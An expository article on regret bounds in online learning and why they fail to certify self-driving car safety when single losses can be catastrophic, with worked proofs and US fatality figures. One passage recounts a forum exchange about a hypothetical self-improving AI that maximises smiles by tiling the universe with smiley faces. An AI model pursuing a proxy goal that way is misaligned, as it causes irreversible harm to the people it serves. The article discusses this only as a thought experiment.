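# What regret bounds from online learning guarantee when one mistake can be catastrophic

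## What online learning is and what a regret bound promises

Online learning is the branch of machine learning that studies algorithms that make a sequence of decisions and adjust after each one. It is used in investment, advertising, routing and robotics. Its best-known theorems are regret bounds, which limit how far an algorithm's total loss can exceed that of the best strategy on some list. Loss is a number that scores how badly a decision turned out. Suppose a car manufacturer proves a regret bound for the algorithm that decides when its cars brake, merge and overtake. Does that bound show that the cars are safe?

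A proven regret bound limits how much more a system can lose in total, over many decisions, than some other strategy would have lost. Whether that makes the system safe depends on how large the loss from a single decision can be and on how well the other strategy drives.

### Decisions in rounds

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, introduces online learning by contrasting it with batch learning. In batch learning, an engineer collects training data, fits a model and deploys it, and the model then stays fixed. Guarantees for such a model rest on the assumption that new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Deployment can break this assumption even when nobody intends harm. Seldin gives the example of a program that predicts congestion on a network link, whose predictions become wrong once operators reroute traffic based on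 them. Online learning combines collecting data, analysing them and acting on them in a single loop, and its theory does not assume that new data come from the same distribution as past data.

The loop runs in rounds. A round is one decision by the learner, followed by a loss, and T is the number of rounds. Each round has the same steps:

1. The learner chooses one of the available actions, possibly at random.
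2. The environment reveals the losses for that round, either for every action or only for the action taken. In the standard version each loss lies between 0 and 1.
3. The learner suffers the loss of the action it chose, and takes what it has seen into the next round.

The protocol doesn't restrict where the losses come from. They may follow a stable pattern, drift, or come from an adversary who knows the learner's algorithm and chooses losses to hurt it. In a survey of online learning, Cesa-Bianchi and Orabona trace the adversarial case to work on repeated games in the 1950s by Robbins, Blackwell and Hannan, where the data were an opponent's moves. Seldin gives spam filtering as a modern example, since spammers rewrite their messages to get past the filter.

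An oblivious adversary sets all the losses before the first round, while an adaptive adversary chooses them as the game proceeds and can react to what the learner has done. Seldin's book covers only oblivious adversaries. Traffic is probably closer to an adaptive adversary, because other drivers respond to a car that cuts in front of them.

### What regret compares

If an adversary may choose the losses, no algorithm can guarantee a small total, because the adversary can set every loss to 1. Theorists therefore use a more modest standard, comparing the learner with a fixed list of N strategies, called experts, that it can follow. In the simplest game, an expert is one action repeated in every round. *Online Universal Learning from Information-theoretic Perspective* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2026) defines an expert more broadly, as a function from inputs to predictions. Under that definition,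 a complete driving policy that brakes at one junction and accelerates at the next counts as a single expert, because its rule stays fixed even when its actions change.

The comparator is the strategy against which one measures the learner's total loss, and it is usually the best expert in hindsight, meaning whichever expert has the smallest total once all T rounds are over. Then

regret = (the learner's total loss over T rounds) − (the comparator's total loss over the same T rounds).

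The comparator is the same expert in every round, so a learner with small regret may still do much worse than someone who knew which expert to follow in each round. Some theorists use comparators that change over time, as Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi notes in his foreword to the 2026 edition of Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019), but "regret" without a qualifier nearly always means regret against a fixed comparator.

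A regret bound is useful when it grows more slowly than T. If regret grew in proportion to T, the learner could remain worse than the comparator by the same average amount per round. If it grows like √T, the average gap per round shrinks towards zero. Algorithms with this property are called "no-regret", which *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (2017) defines as average regret going to zero as T goes to infinity. The name is a little misleading because total regret can still grow, and the total matters when the losses are injuries. If regret is exactly √T, it is 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the total grows tenfold while the average gap falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

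### What the learner gets to see

How fast regret can shrink depends on the feedback the learner gets. Under full information, the learner sees the loss of every action after each round. Seldin's standard example is the stock market, where an investor can look up the next day how every stock did, including the ones she did not buy. Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. In the usual example, a doctor who gives a patient one treatment never finds out how that patient would have done on another.

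A self-driving car on the road gets bandit feedback. If it brakes for a shape at the roadside, it does not learn what would have happened had it driven on. Engineers can estimate that outcome by replaying the scene in a simulator. This gives the learner something like full information, but the losses for the untried actions are only as accurate as the simulator.

The difference matters for safety because a learner with bandit feedback has to explore, meaning it must try actions to find out how bad they are. Seldin points out that an algorithm that never tries an action gets no data from it. Exploring does little harm when the choice is between two advertisements, but it is much more dangerous when one of the untested actions is to overtake on a bend.

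### Hedge, with three experts

The standard algorithm for the full-information game is Hedge, also known as exponential weights. *Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback* (2020) credits it to Vovk, to Littlestone and Warmuth, and to Freund and Schapire, in papers from 1990 to 1997. It keeps one number per expert, a weight, and all the weights start at 1. In each round the learner picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows it. When the losses come in, the learner updates every weight, in the form that the textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives:

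new weight = old weight × e^(−η × loss)

Here η (eta) is the learning rate, a positive number that sets how much a loss reduces an expert's weight. An expert with zero loss keeps its weight. No weight ever reaches zero, so an expert that starts badly can recover.

Suppose a car has to merge onto a motorway repeatedly, with three experts to choose from: wait for a large gap, match the speed of the traffic, or squeeze into the first gap. A smooth merge has loss 0, and one that forces somebody to brake or leaves the car stranded on the ramp has loss 1. η is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, so a loss of 1 halves an expert's weight. Each time, a simulator helps the learner see all three losses.

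| Round | Probabilities (hang back, match, squeeze) | Losses | Learner's expected loss | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 0.5, 1, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.60 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.125 |

The learner's expected total loss is about 2.02. Hanging back lost 2, matching speed lost 1 and squeezing in lost 3, so matching speed is the comparator and the expected regret is about 1.02. That is a poor result for three rounds, and Hedge needs many more before the average regret per round becomes small. In round 4 the learner would match speed with probability 0.57, but it would still follow the worst expert and squeeze in with probability 0.14, or about once in seven merges. A driver who matched speed, then hung back, then matched speed again would have lost nothing, but the regret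 calculation excludes that driver.

In practice, the learning rate η is set according to the length of the game, T. When T is known in advance, *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) sets η proportional to √(log N / T), so updates are smaller in longer games.

The random choice is essential. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) states this as a theorem about deterministic algorithms, which always do the same thing after the same history. An adversary can run a copy of such an algorithm to find out its next choice. In each round the adversary gives loss 1 to that choice and loss 0 to every other expert. After T rounds the learner has lost T, but the N experts' losses also add up to T, so at least one expert has lost no more than T/N. With three experts and 300 rounds, any deterministic algorithm loses 300 while the best expert loses at most 100,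 so the regret is at least 200. If the learner chooses at random, the adversary can't be sure of its next choice. The guarantee then concerns expected loss, which is an average over the learner's random choices, and the loss in a single run can be higher.

For losses between 0 and 1, Hedge's expected regret grows no faster than √(T log N), up to a constant, and no algorithm can improve on that rate in the worst case. Under bandit feedback, a variant of Hedge called EXP3 uses estimated losses because it observes only the loss of the action it takes. If that action had probability 1/10, EXP3 multiplies the observed loss by 10 to compensate for the nine times in ten when it would not have observed that action's loss. According to *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning*, EXP3's regret grows like √(T N log N). With a hundred actions, the extra factor of √N makes the bound ten times as large.

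### Why anyone would want such a guarantee

Hedge's bound holds for every sequence of losses within a fixed range. This is startling to someone used to statistics, because the bound requires no assumption about how the losses arise. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued this point for a general audience in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014), posted on the forum LessWrong. He was arguing with Bayesians, who start from a prior probability for each way the data might arise. He used online learning as a counterexample to the common charge that the methods of the rival frequentist school need a correct model or data drawn independently from one distribution.

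His illustration is a man at the races who knows nothing about horses. Before each race, he watches other people bet and then places his own bet. He can guarantee that after a fairly small number of races he will do almost as well overall as the best of these bettors. This holds even if there are a billion of them, if their results are correlated in complicated ways, or if somebody is fixing the races.

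The regret bound for Hedge depends on the number of advisers, N, only through √(log N), so going from three advisers to a billion multiplies the bound by a little over four. A car maker could therefore put an enormous range of driving policies on the list while increasing the bound rather little, at least with full information.

A reply on Chris Stucchio's site, *adversarial bandit is not statistics problem*, objected to the example, arguing that playing against an omniscient adversary is game theory and has no place in an argument about statistics. This objection is about labels and doesn't affect the theorem. But a regret bound does differ from a statistical estimate in that it doesn't measure anything about the world, such as how often a certain car crashes per million kilometres. The bound holds whether crashes are rare or constant, so a safety assessor can't use it to tell which is the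 case.

### The price

Steinhardt acknowledged that the result is strong because it measures error relative to the best model on the list, not in absolute terms. He said the learner's error will be small if at least one of the models has a small error. In the betting story, if all the other bettors are fools, the man at the races will lose money at about the same rate as the least foolish of them.

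The car's safety therefore depends mostly on the quality of the policies on the list. If every policy fails to see pedestrians in dark clothing, the learner can hit such pedestrians as often as the best policy does and have no regret, so the theorem still holds. Evidence that one of the experts drives safely must come from somewhere other than the theorem, and an assessor who has it might fairly ask why the car does not simply use that expert.

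The second requirement is that losses fall within a fixed range. This is harmless in the betting story, where a man can lose only what he stakes. In driving, the range has to include catastrophes, failures so bad that even one is unacceptable, such as killing a pedestrian. To apply the theorem, somebody has to assign that death a number. The bound grows in proportion to the loss range B, the largest difference between the losses of two available actions in any one round. The death then counts as a large term in a sum, and a long run of smooth merges can dilute it in the average. Most people would say that this misses what makes the death a catastrophe.

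The comments under Steinhardt's post contain an early argument about this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, asked how an online learning algorithm would handle a self-improving AI whose goal is to produce smiles. In every past case the AI has done so by making people happy, but once it is powerful enough, it covers the universe with tiny smiling faces. The losses are low until that point, and then there is an irreversible one.

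Steinhardt doubted that an agent intelligent enough to act at a human level would be so easily confused by a change of context, and another commenter replied that humans are confused by such changes all the time. Steinhardt also suggested letting the learner consult its programmer for a small fixed penalty. But he conceded the main point, that "if we make literally no assumptions, then we're completely screwed". Without assumptions, no one can prove even that moving a speck of dust won't blow up the universe.

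Steinhardt also thought that a mild assumption would not help, such as assuming that the losses come from a computer program of limited length. For every program that fits the past, another that is not much longer behaves identically up to the present and then assigns an enormous loss to whatever the learner does next. The learner cannot use past rounds to tell the two programs apart. Steinhardt added that a Bayesian is in no better position, since giving the second program a low prior probability only assumes that the enormous loss is unlikely.

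Likewise, the car's ten million uneventful merges do not establish that the next one will have a loss of at most 1. That limit is a premise of the theorem, and an engineer has to justify it from outside the data, for instance from how much damage a vehicle of a given mass can do at a given speed.

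## Finding the loss range in a regret bound

Once an engineer has justified a limit on the damage from one decision, they need to find where that limit enters the regret bound. It often isn't visible in the published theorem, which usually assumes that every loss lies in [0, 1], so the loss range B equals 1 and drops out of the formula.

Rescaling the losses puts their range back into the bound. If every loss lies between a and a + B, subtracting a from each loss and dividing by B gives losses in [0, 1], which the theorem covers. The subtraction changes the learner's total and the comparator's total by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the regret, but the division also divides the regret by B. In the original units, the regret is therefore at most B times the published bound. For example, if losses range from 0 to 1,000, a published bound of 50 becomes 50,000.

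The loss range is the width of the interval that contains the losses. Losses in [−1, 1] therefore have a range of 2, and a theorem for losses of absolute value at most M allows a range of 2M.

### The Hedge bound, step by step

A short proof explains why the rescaling trick gives the right answer for Hedge. This version follows the lecture notes *Interactive Machine Learning* (Jamieson, 2026), but restores B because the notes treat losses in [0, 1]. The proof tracks W, the sum of all N weights, and bounds its final value from above and below. H is the learner's expected total loss, and L* is the total loss of the best expert.

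1. Every weight starts at 1, so W starts at N. In each round Hedge multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss). This multiplies W by the average of e^(−η × loss) under the learner's current probabilities.
2. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, limits that average. If a random loss X lies in an interval of width B, then ln E[e^(−ηX)] ≤ −η E[X] + η²B²/8.
3. Adding up the T rounds gives ln W ≤ ln N − ηH + η²B²T/8 at the end of the game.
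4. W is also at least as large as the best expert's own weight, which is e^(−ηL*). So ln W ≥ −ηL*.
5. Putting the two limits together and dividing by η gives H − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηB²T/8.

B enters only at step 2. It is squared because the lemma depends on a variance, and a quantity confined to an interval of width B has a variance of at most B²/4.

The first term of the result, (ln N)/η, is the cost of starting with equal weights on all N experts, and a high learning rate reduces it. The second, ηB²T/8, is the cost of overreacting to single rounds, and a high learning rate increases it. The two are equal, and their sum is smallest, when η = √(8 ln N / T) / B. Each term is then B√(T ln N / 8), and

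regret ≤ B√(T ln N / 2).

The three-round merging game can be used to check the formula in step 5. With three experts, B = 1 and η = 0.693, the formula gives an upper bound on regret of 1.59 + 0.26 = 1.85. The game's expected regret was 1.02, below this bound.

The best learning rate, η, has B in its denominator, so a loss range wide enough to include a catastrophe makes Hedge extremely slow to learn from smaller losses. This effect is not visible in the final formula. With three experts, 10,000 rounds and B = 1, η is about 0.03, and a loss of 1 reduces an expert's weight by about 3%. With B = 1,000, η is about 0.00003. If one expert then loses 1 more than another in every round, its weight after all 10,000 rounds is still 74% of the other's, so the learner still follows it about three-quarters as often.

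### Only differences within a round count

Suppose heavy rain adds 5 to the loss of every action in some round. Hedge multiplies every weight by an extra e^(−5η), which cancels when the weights are turned into probabilities, so the learner's later choices don't change. The learner's total loss and the comparator's both rise by 5, so the regret doesn't change either.

We can therefore subtract each round's smallest loss from all the losses in that round before applying the theorem. The resulting losses lie between 0 and the largest difference between two actions' losses in that round, so B depends only on these differences. A manufacturer can't reduce B by scoring a fatal crash as 0 and an ordinary trip as −1,000, because the difference is still 1,000.

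If a collision is unavoidable, so that every available action leads to the same crash, the round adds nothing to B or to the regret. A car that follows bad policies into such situations may therefore have low regret if all the policies on the list lead there.

### Why no algorithm can remove the factor B

A coin-flipping argument shows that no algorithm, even one better than Hedge, can avoid the factor B in the worst case. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice*, credit the construction to Thomas Cover, who described it in 1965.

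In each round, the environment flips a fair coin to set the losses of two experts. On heads, the first expert loses B and the second loses nothing. On tails, the losses are swapped. Past flips carry no information about the next one, so the learner's expected loss is B/2 per round, or BT/2 over T rounds, whatever probabilities it uses to choose between the experts.

The comparator is whichever expert lost fewer flips. Its average loss is somewhat less than BT/2 because heads and tails usually come out uneven. With four flips there are 16 equally likely sequences. In six of them each expert loses twice, in eight the luckier expert loses once, and in two it never loses. The best expert therefore loses 1.25B on average and the learner loses 2B, so the expected regret is 0.75B.

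For general T, the better expert loses B × (T − D)/2, where D is the gap between the number of heads and the number of tails. The regret is thus B/2 times the expected gap. That gap is the distance a random walk has travelled from its starting point after T steps, which approaches √(2T/π) on average, so

expected regret ≈ B√(T / 2π).

This is an average over coin sequences, so the learner's regret is at least this large on some sequence. The argument holds for every learner, so no algorithm has a worst-case regret bound below this figure, which is proportional to B.

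For two experts and B = 1, the best achievable regret over T rounds is √(T/2π), apart from a small constant. *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) describes Cover's algorithm, whose regret never exceeds √(T/2π) + 1/2. Hedge's bound for two experts is about one and a half times as large. Harvey, Liaw and colleagues proved in *Optimal anytime regret with two experts* (2020) that when the number of rounds isn't known in advance, the best achievable regret after t rounds is γ√t/2, where γ is a fixed constant from the study of Brownian motion. According to Gravin and colleagues, Hedge's √(T ln N / 2) is the best possible bound when T and N are both large. Better algorithms can therefore improve the constant a little, but B multiplies all of these results.

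The coin game differs from roads in that somebody suffers the maximum loss in every round. A variant in which the large losses are rare appears below.

### Where B sits in bandit and convex bounds

An assessor will also meet two other families of theorems. In one, the learner chooses among K actions and receives bandit feedback. In the other, called online convex optimisation, it picks a point, such as a braking force, from a continuous set, and each loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of that point. Jamieson proves a bound for each, and these bounds compare with the Hedge bound as follows.

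| Setting and algorithm | Condition in the theorem | Published bound | With the loss range restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| N experts, full information: Hedge | losses in [0, 1] | √(T ln N / 2) | B√(T ln N / 2) |
| K actions, bandit feedback: EXP3 | losses in [−1, 1] | √(12KT ln K) | B√(3KT ln K) |
| Convex set: online gradient descent | gradients no longer than G, set of diameter D | DG√T | DG stands where B stood |

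In the bandit bound, part of the regret comes from deliberate exploration. Jamieson's version of EXP3 picks an action uniformly at random, regardless of its weights, in a small fraction of rounds. With ten actions and a million rounds, his settings give about 2,770 such rounds. Each action, including the worst, is picked in about 277 of them, and the loss from the worst action can be as high as B each time.

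Under bandit feedback, we also can no longer subtract a constant from every loss in a round without affecting the algorithm. EXP3 scales up the one loss it observes and counts all the others as zero. If rain adds 5 to every loss, the observed loss goes up but the others still count as zero, so the weights change. B should therefore be the width of a single interval that contains every loss in every round. The coin-flip lower bound still applies, because a learner with less feedback cannot do better.

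After each round of online gradient descent, the learner computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a step the opposite way. If the step carries it outside the allowed set, it moves back to the nearest allowed point. Its regret is at most D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2, where η is the step size. As in the Hedge formula, one term depends on how far the learner may have to move and the other on how steep the losses can be. The best step size, D/(G√T), gives a bound of DG√T.

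The product DG replaces B because a convex loss that rises by at most G per unit of distance can differ by at most DG between two points of the set. DG may be much larger than the true range. For example, one can treat the experts game as a convex problem in which the learner picks a list of N probabilities. The diameter of that set is √2 and the gradient can be as long as B√N, so gradient descent has the bound B√(2NT). For a thousand experts, this is about 24 times Hedge's bound on the same game.

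Convexity is also a strong condition in driving. If a lorry has stopped in the road, steering to the left or right of it is safe, but the average of the two steers into it, so the loss can't be convex.

Some bounds depend on the loss range without showing it, because it is set to 1. For squared error, with predictions and outcomes in [0, 1], Jamieson proves that the regret is at most 2 ln N however long the game lasts. If predictions and outcomes instead lie in an interval of width Y, the bound is 2Y² ln N.

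Investment is an exception. Jamieson scores an investor by the logarithm of her returns and shows that the investor can stay within ln N of the best of N stocks, even though the loss on a single stock is infinite if its price falls to zero. She avoids an infinite loss by splitting her money. If she puts half in a stock that falls to zero and half in one that holds its value, her loss is ln 2, about 0.69. A driver can't split a decision this way, because he has to choose a single action.

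### Algorithms that adapt to an unknown range

The algorithms discussed so far need B before the first round because the learning rate depends on it, and a wrong value can void the guarantee. Mhammedi (2021), in *Adaptivity in Online and Statistical Learning*, notes that many algorithms for online convex optimization take a bound on the gradients as input and may miss their promised regret if the actual gradients exceed it. Much research has therefore gone into algorithms that learn the scale of the losses as they run.

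*Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) introduced AdaHedge, a well-known algorithm for the experts setting. In the Hedge proof, ηB²/8 is a worst-case estimate of how much regret one round of overreaction can add. AdaHedge instead measures this amount after each round, keeps a running total Δ, and sets the learning rate to (ln N)/Δ. A round in which the experts' losses differ sharply adds a lot to Δ, which lowers the learning rate and makes later updates more cautious. Multiplying every loss by 1,000 leaves AdaHedge's weights unchanged.

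The large loss remains in the regret bound, however. An earlier algorithm by Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz, which AdaHedge refines, has a regret of at most 2R√(T ln N) + 39R ln N for three or more experts, where R is the range of the losses that occurred. AdaHedge has a bound of the same form with half the leading term. R stays small and the bound is good unless an expert has a catastrophe during the game, in which case R is the size of the catastrophe. Someone who has to approve the system before deployment doesn't know whether that will happen, so they have to use the worst-case value of R.

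*When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* (Moulin, Esposito and van der Hoeven, 2025) describes how several algorithms handle a loss larger than any before it. They reduce the loss to the previous maximum before updating the weights, so a loss of 1,000 after a long run of losses up to 1 counts as 1 in the update. The amounts removed add up to no more than the largest loss in the whole game, so the regret bound gains one extra term of that size. This protects the weights from an extreme update, but the learner still suffers the full loss of 1,000.

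The convex results follow the same pattern. *The Cost of Adaptivity* (2026) presents an algorithm that does not need to know G and has regret at most a constant times D√(sum of the squared gradient lengths). If every gradient has length G, that is DG√T again, which matches the lower bound. In *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026), the regret shrinks with the comparator's loss, but even if that loss is zero, a term proportional to the gradient bound times a measure of the set's width remains. For squared error, *Online Algorithm for Aggregating Experts' Predictions with Unbounded Quadratic Loss* (2025) proposes a learning rate that adjusts to the largest loss seen so far.

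### Losses with no upper limit

The algorithms above still assume that a largest loss exists or will appear. Other results allow unbounded losses and require only that enormous ones be rare. This condition is placed on a moment of the losses, meaning the average of some power of their size. Losses of this kind are called heavy-tailed, and the usual examples are financial returns and electricity prices.

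Moulin and colleagues assume that, whatever has happened so far, each expert's squared loss in the next round averages at most θ. They first show that the older range-adaptive algorithms do poorly under this assumption. A loss that is √n with probability 1/n and otherwise zero has an average square of exactly 1, yet the largest of n independent draws averages at least √n/2. A game with N experts and T rounds has NT draws, so the supposedly minor "largest loss" term can reach the order of √(NT). With a thousand experts, a million rounds and θ = 4, the largest loss in their construction averages at least 15,800, while the main term √(θT ln N) is about 5,300.

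Their own algorithms leave the largest observations out of the weight updates altogether and achieve a regret of order √(θT ln N), without anyone having to supply θ or the range. Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, extend this to losses so wild that even the average square may be infinite. They require only that the (1+ε)-th power averages at most θ, for some ε between 0 and 1. The best achievable regret then has the order

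(θT)^(1/(1+ε)) × (ln N)^(ε/(1+ε)),

and one of their algorithms attains it without knowing ε or θ. With ε = 1 this is the earlier √(θT ln N). With ε = 1/2 it grows like T^(2/3), so heavier tails make the regret grow faster. For convex problems, *Online Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails* (2025) has a comparable result, GD√T + σDT^(1/p), in which σ limits a moment of the noise in the gradients and replaces a hard cap on that noise.

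The bound √(θT ln N) still depends on B through θ. Consider an expert that loses B with probability q in each round and nothing otherwise. Its average squared loss is qB², so θ = qB² and the bound becomes B√(qT ln N). The weaker condition of Shibukawa and Ito gives B(qT)^(1/(1+ε)) × (ln N)^(ε/(1+ε)). Both bounds are proportional to B, so the improvement comes entirely from q, and it is large if catastrophes are very unlikely.

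But q is now an assumption, and the assessor has to show that in every round, after any history, each expert on the list has a catastrophe with probability at most q. Anyone who could show this would already know most of what a safety assessment is meant to establish. A single reckless policy on the list also raises θ for all the experts. The problem is worse under bandit feedback. Shibukawa and Ito cite a proof by Genalti and colleagues that, without further assumptions, no bandit algorithm can match the best possible regret unless it is given both ε and θ, so someone has to know in advance how heavy the tails are.

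Shibukawa and Ito also give a variant of the coin game in which large losses are rare. One hidden expert never incurs a loss. Each of the others independently loses B with a small probability q in each round, and the learner sees every expert's losses. Although the comparator now has zero loss, they prove that for any learner, some choice of the hidden expert makes the expected regret at least (B ln N)/128. This holds when there are at least four experts, q is at most 1/8 and the game lasts at least (ln N)/(8q) rounds.

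The constant 1/128 is small, and for long games a direct calculation gives a much larger figure. A loss shows that an expert is unsafe, but a round without a loss does not distinguish the safe expert from the others that have yet to lose. A sensible learner therefore follows any expert with a clean record and drops it at its first loss. When m experts still have clean records and the next one fails, the chance that the learner was following that one is 1/m. Adding these chances from m = N down to m = 2 gives roughly ln N − 0.4 losses of size B. The average is exactly 0.5 such losses with two experts and about 6.5 with a thousand. No learner can do better on average over which expert is safe, because it cannot tell the experts with clean records apart.

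The regret arises because the learner does not know which expert is safe. Mhammedi describes a line of work, begun by Bubeck and colleagues, in which each expert has its own loss range and the regret against an expert grows only with that expert's range. Regret against an expert that can never lose more than 1 then stays small even if other experts could lose 1,000. As Moulin and colleagues note, the original result requires every expert's loss range in advance, so the engineer must already know which experts cannot cause a catastrophe.

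## Converting the bound into a number of crashes

A bound in units of loss is hard to judge, because the engineer chose the units. Dividing it by B turns it into a number of catastrophes, which an assessor can compare with a number that people already put up with. For a car, the conversion goes as follows:

1. Decide how much driving counts as one round.
2. Work out T, the number of rounds in the period that the guarantee has to cover.
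3. Count the policies on the list, N.
4. Set B to the loss of a fatal crash, with a smooth round at 0, and divide the bound by B. The result is the number of fatal crashes that the bound permits beyond the comparator's own.
5. Compare that number with the excess that would be tolerable over the same amount of driving.

For Hedge, step 4 gives √(T ln N / 2), which does not depend on B. Raising the penalty for a fatal crash from 1,000 to a million therefore doesn't reduce the number of crashes the bound allows. The bound and the loss from one crash both rise a thousandfold, so their ratio stays the same.

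The number from step 4 is slightly too low, because dividing this way assumes that all the excess loss comes from crashes, and lower ordinary losses can offset crashes in the total. Suppose a fatal crash adds 10 million units of loss, and the ordinary losses of two policies, for harsh braking and delay, differ by at most one unit a mile. Over 100 million miles, a learner that drives more smoothly than the comparator can have up to 100 million units less ordinary loss, enough to offset ten more fatal crashes.

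### Trivial bounds and practically empty ones

A regret bound of BT or more is trivial, because even a learner that incurs the maximum loss in every round has regret of at most BT.

Hedge's regret bound falls below BT once T exceeds (ln N)/2. With 1,000 policies, this happens in the fourth round. Suppose instead that a manufacturer treats every possible setting of a neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters as a separate policy. Then ln N is about 11 billion, and over 100 million rounds the bound is about 745 million excess crashes, or more than seven per round. The bound stays trivial for the first 5.5 billion rounds.

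A bound is practically empty if it is true but permits more harm than anyone would tolerate. Such a bound may be far below BT, so comparing it with BT isn't enough to identify it. The assessor also needs a figure for tolerable harm, which for cars can come from the crash record of human drivers.

### One decision per mile for 100 million miles

The latest full-year US figures come from *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), by the federal road-safety agency NHTSA. It estimates 36,640 deaths in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. Some crashes kill more than one person, and *Quick Facts 2024* lists 39,254 deaths in 36,297 fatal crashes in 2024. If the same ratio held in 2025, there were about 1.02 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

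One fatal crash per 100 million miles is a fair round number for human drivers. NHTSA's national estimate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). The agency's state estimates for 2025 ranged from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, and it expects to revise its 2025 national estimate slightly.

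Suppose a manufacturer runs Hedge over 1,000 driving policies for 100 million miles, with one decision per mile. With T = 10⁸ and ln N ≈ 6.9, the bound allows up to √(10⁸ × 6.9 / 2) ≈ 18,600 more fatal crashes than the best policy would have. Human drivers would have about one fatal crash over the same distance. Americans drive that far roughly every sixteen minutes, and 18,600 is about half the number of fatal crashes in the United States in all of 2024.

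The trivial bound would permit 100 million crashes, so Hedge's bound is over 5,000 times better and still practically empty.

Shortening the list of policies doesn't help much; with only two, the bound still permits about 5,900 excess crashes. A better algorithm wouldn't help much either, because any learner that chooses between two policies for 100 million rounds has an expected excess of about 3,990 in the coin-flipping game described earlier.

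All these figures assume full information, so a simulator has to compute the loss of all 1,000 policies on every mile. For bandit feedback, Jamieson analyses a variant of EXP3 for policies that recommend actions from a small common set, so that one observed loss gives information about every policy that gave the chosen action some probability. With K actions, N policies and losses rescaled to a range of B, his proof gives a regret of at most B√(3KT ln N). If the car has five possible manoeuvres, the bound allows about 102,000 excess fatal crashes.

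### How much driving would make the bound useful

Because the bound grows like √T, the permitted excess per mile shrinks as the miles add up. For an excess of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which would roughly double the human rate if the best policy drove as safely as people do, √(ln N / 2T) has to fall to 10⁻⁸. This requires

T = 10¹⁶ × (ln N)/2 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁶ miles.

The Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Volume Trends* for December 2025 puts US driving that year at 3,323.8 billion miles. At that pace, it would take about 10,400 years of driving for the bound to reach the target. A target ten times stricter would take a hundred times as long, because the required T grows with the square of the improvement.

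A developer might prefer to report the average excess loss per round, which sounds better. Suppose again that a fatal crash costs 10⁷ ordinary units. The average excess, B√(ln N / 2T), falls below one unit when T exceeds B²(ln N)/2, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ rounds. With one round per mile, that is 104 years of all US driving. An average excess of one unit per mile still allows ten fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about ten times the human rate. An assessor who sees only "less than one unit per round" could easily miss this.

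### The length of a round

One decision per mile is an arbitrary choice. A car adjusts its steering many times a second, while a manufacturer may switch driving policies only once a day or once a year. The table compares several decision frequencies for the same 100 million miles and 1,000 policies. It assumes at most one fatal crash per round.

| Length of one round | Rounds in 100 million miles | Excess fatal crashes permitted | Years of all US driving until the excess is one per 100 million miles |
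|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds at 30 mph | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 644,000 | 12.5 million |
| 1 mile | 10⁸ | 18,600 | 10,400 |
| a 10-mile trip | 10⁷ | 5,900 | 1,040 |
| 10,000 miles | 10⁴ | 186 | about 1 |

Making each round a hundred times longer divides the number of crashes the bound allows by ten. The roads, the policies and the best policy's total are the same in every row. The bound improves because the learner makes fewer choices, so an adversary has fewer chances to exploit them.

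An assessor should therefore check how often the system can actually change policy, and reject a round length chosen to make the bound look good. A manufacturer that claims the 10,000-mile figure must keep each car on the policy it drew for the full 10,000 miles, even if that policy starts to drive badly on the second day. If a long round can contain several fatal crashes, B must cover all of them, which cancels some of the gain. Even with 10,000-mile rounds, the bound allows 186 excess crashes, which is far too many.

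### When the best policy rarely crashes

One objection is that it seems unfair to judge the algorithm by such an unrealistic worst case. Each mile of the coin-flipping game brings a fatal crash for one of the two policies, so even the better one has nearly 50 million crashes in 100 million miles. The learner's excess of 3,990 is tiny beside that total, and nobody would put cars that crash this often on a road.

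The objection is right about the number. A small-loss bound is a regret bound that shrinks when the comparator's own total loss is small, and changing one step of the earlier proof gives such a bound for Hedge. With losses measured in units of B, a fatal crash has a loss of 1. The earlier proof used Hoeffding's lemma, which adds η²/8 in every round, even on a mile when no policy loses anything. Over 100 million miles, these terms account for half of the 18,600 crashes.

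The new step uses the fact that the curve e^(−ηx) lies below the straight line joining its end points at x = 0 and x = 1:

e^(−ηx) ≤ 1 − (1 − e^(−η))x.

If the learner's expected loss in a round is h, the total weight W is then multiplied by at most e^(−(1 − e^(−η))h). When h is 0, this factor is 1, so uneventful miles add nothing to the bound. The rest of the proof goes through as before and limits the learner's expected total loss H:

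H ≤ (ηL* + ln N) / (1 − e^(−η)),

where L* is the best policy's total loss. Setting η = ln(1 + √(2 ln N / L*)) and simplifying gives

regret ≤ √(2L* ln N) + ln N.

The bound no longer contains T, and it doesn't depend on the length of a round as long as no round contains more than one fatal crash. With 1,000 policies, the permitted excess depends on the best policy's record as follows.

| Fatal crashes by the best policy (L*) | Excess fatal crashes permitted |
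|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 44 |
| 10,000 | 379 |
| 1 million | 3,720 |
| 25 million | 18,600 |

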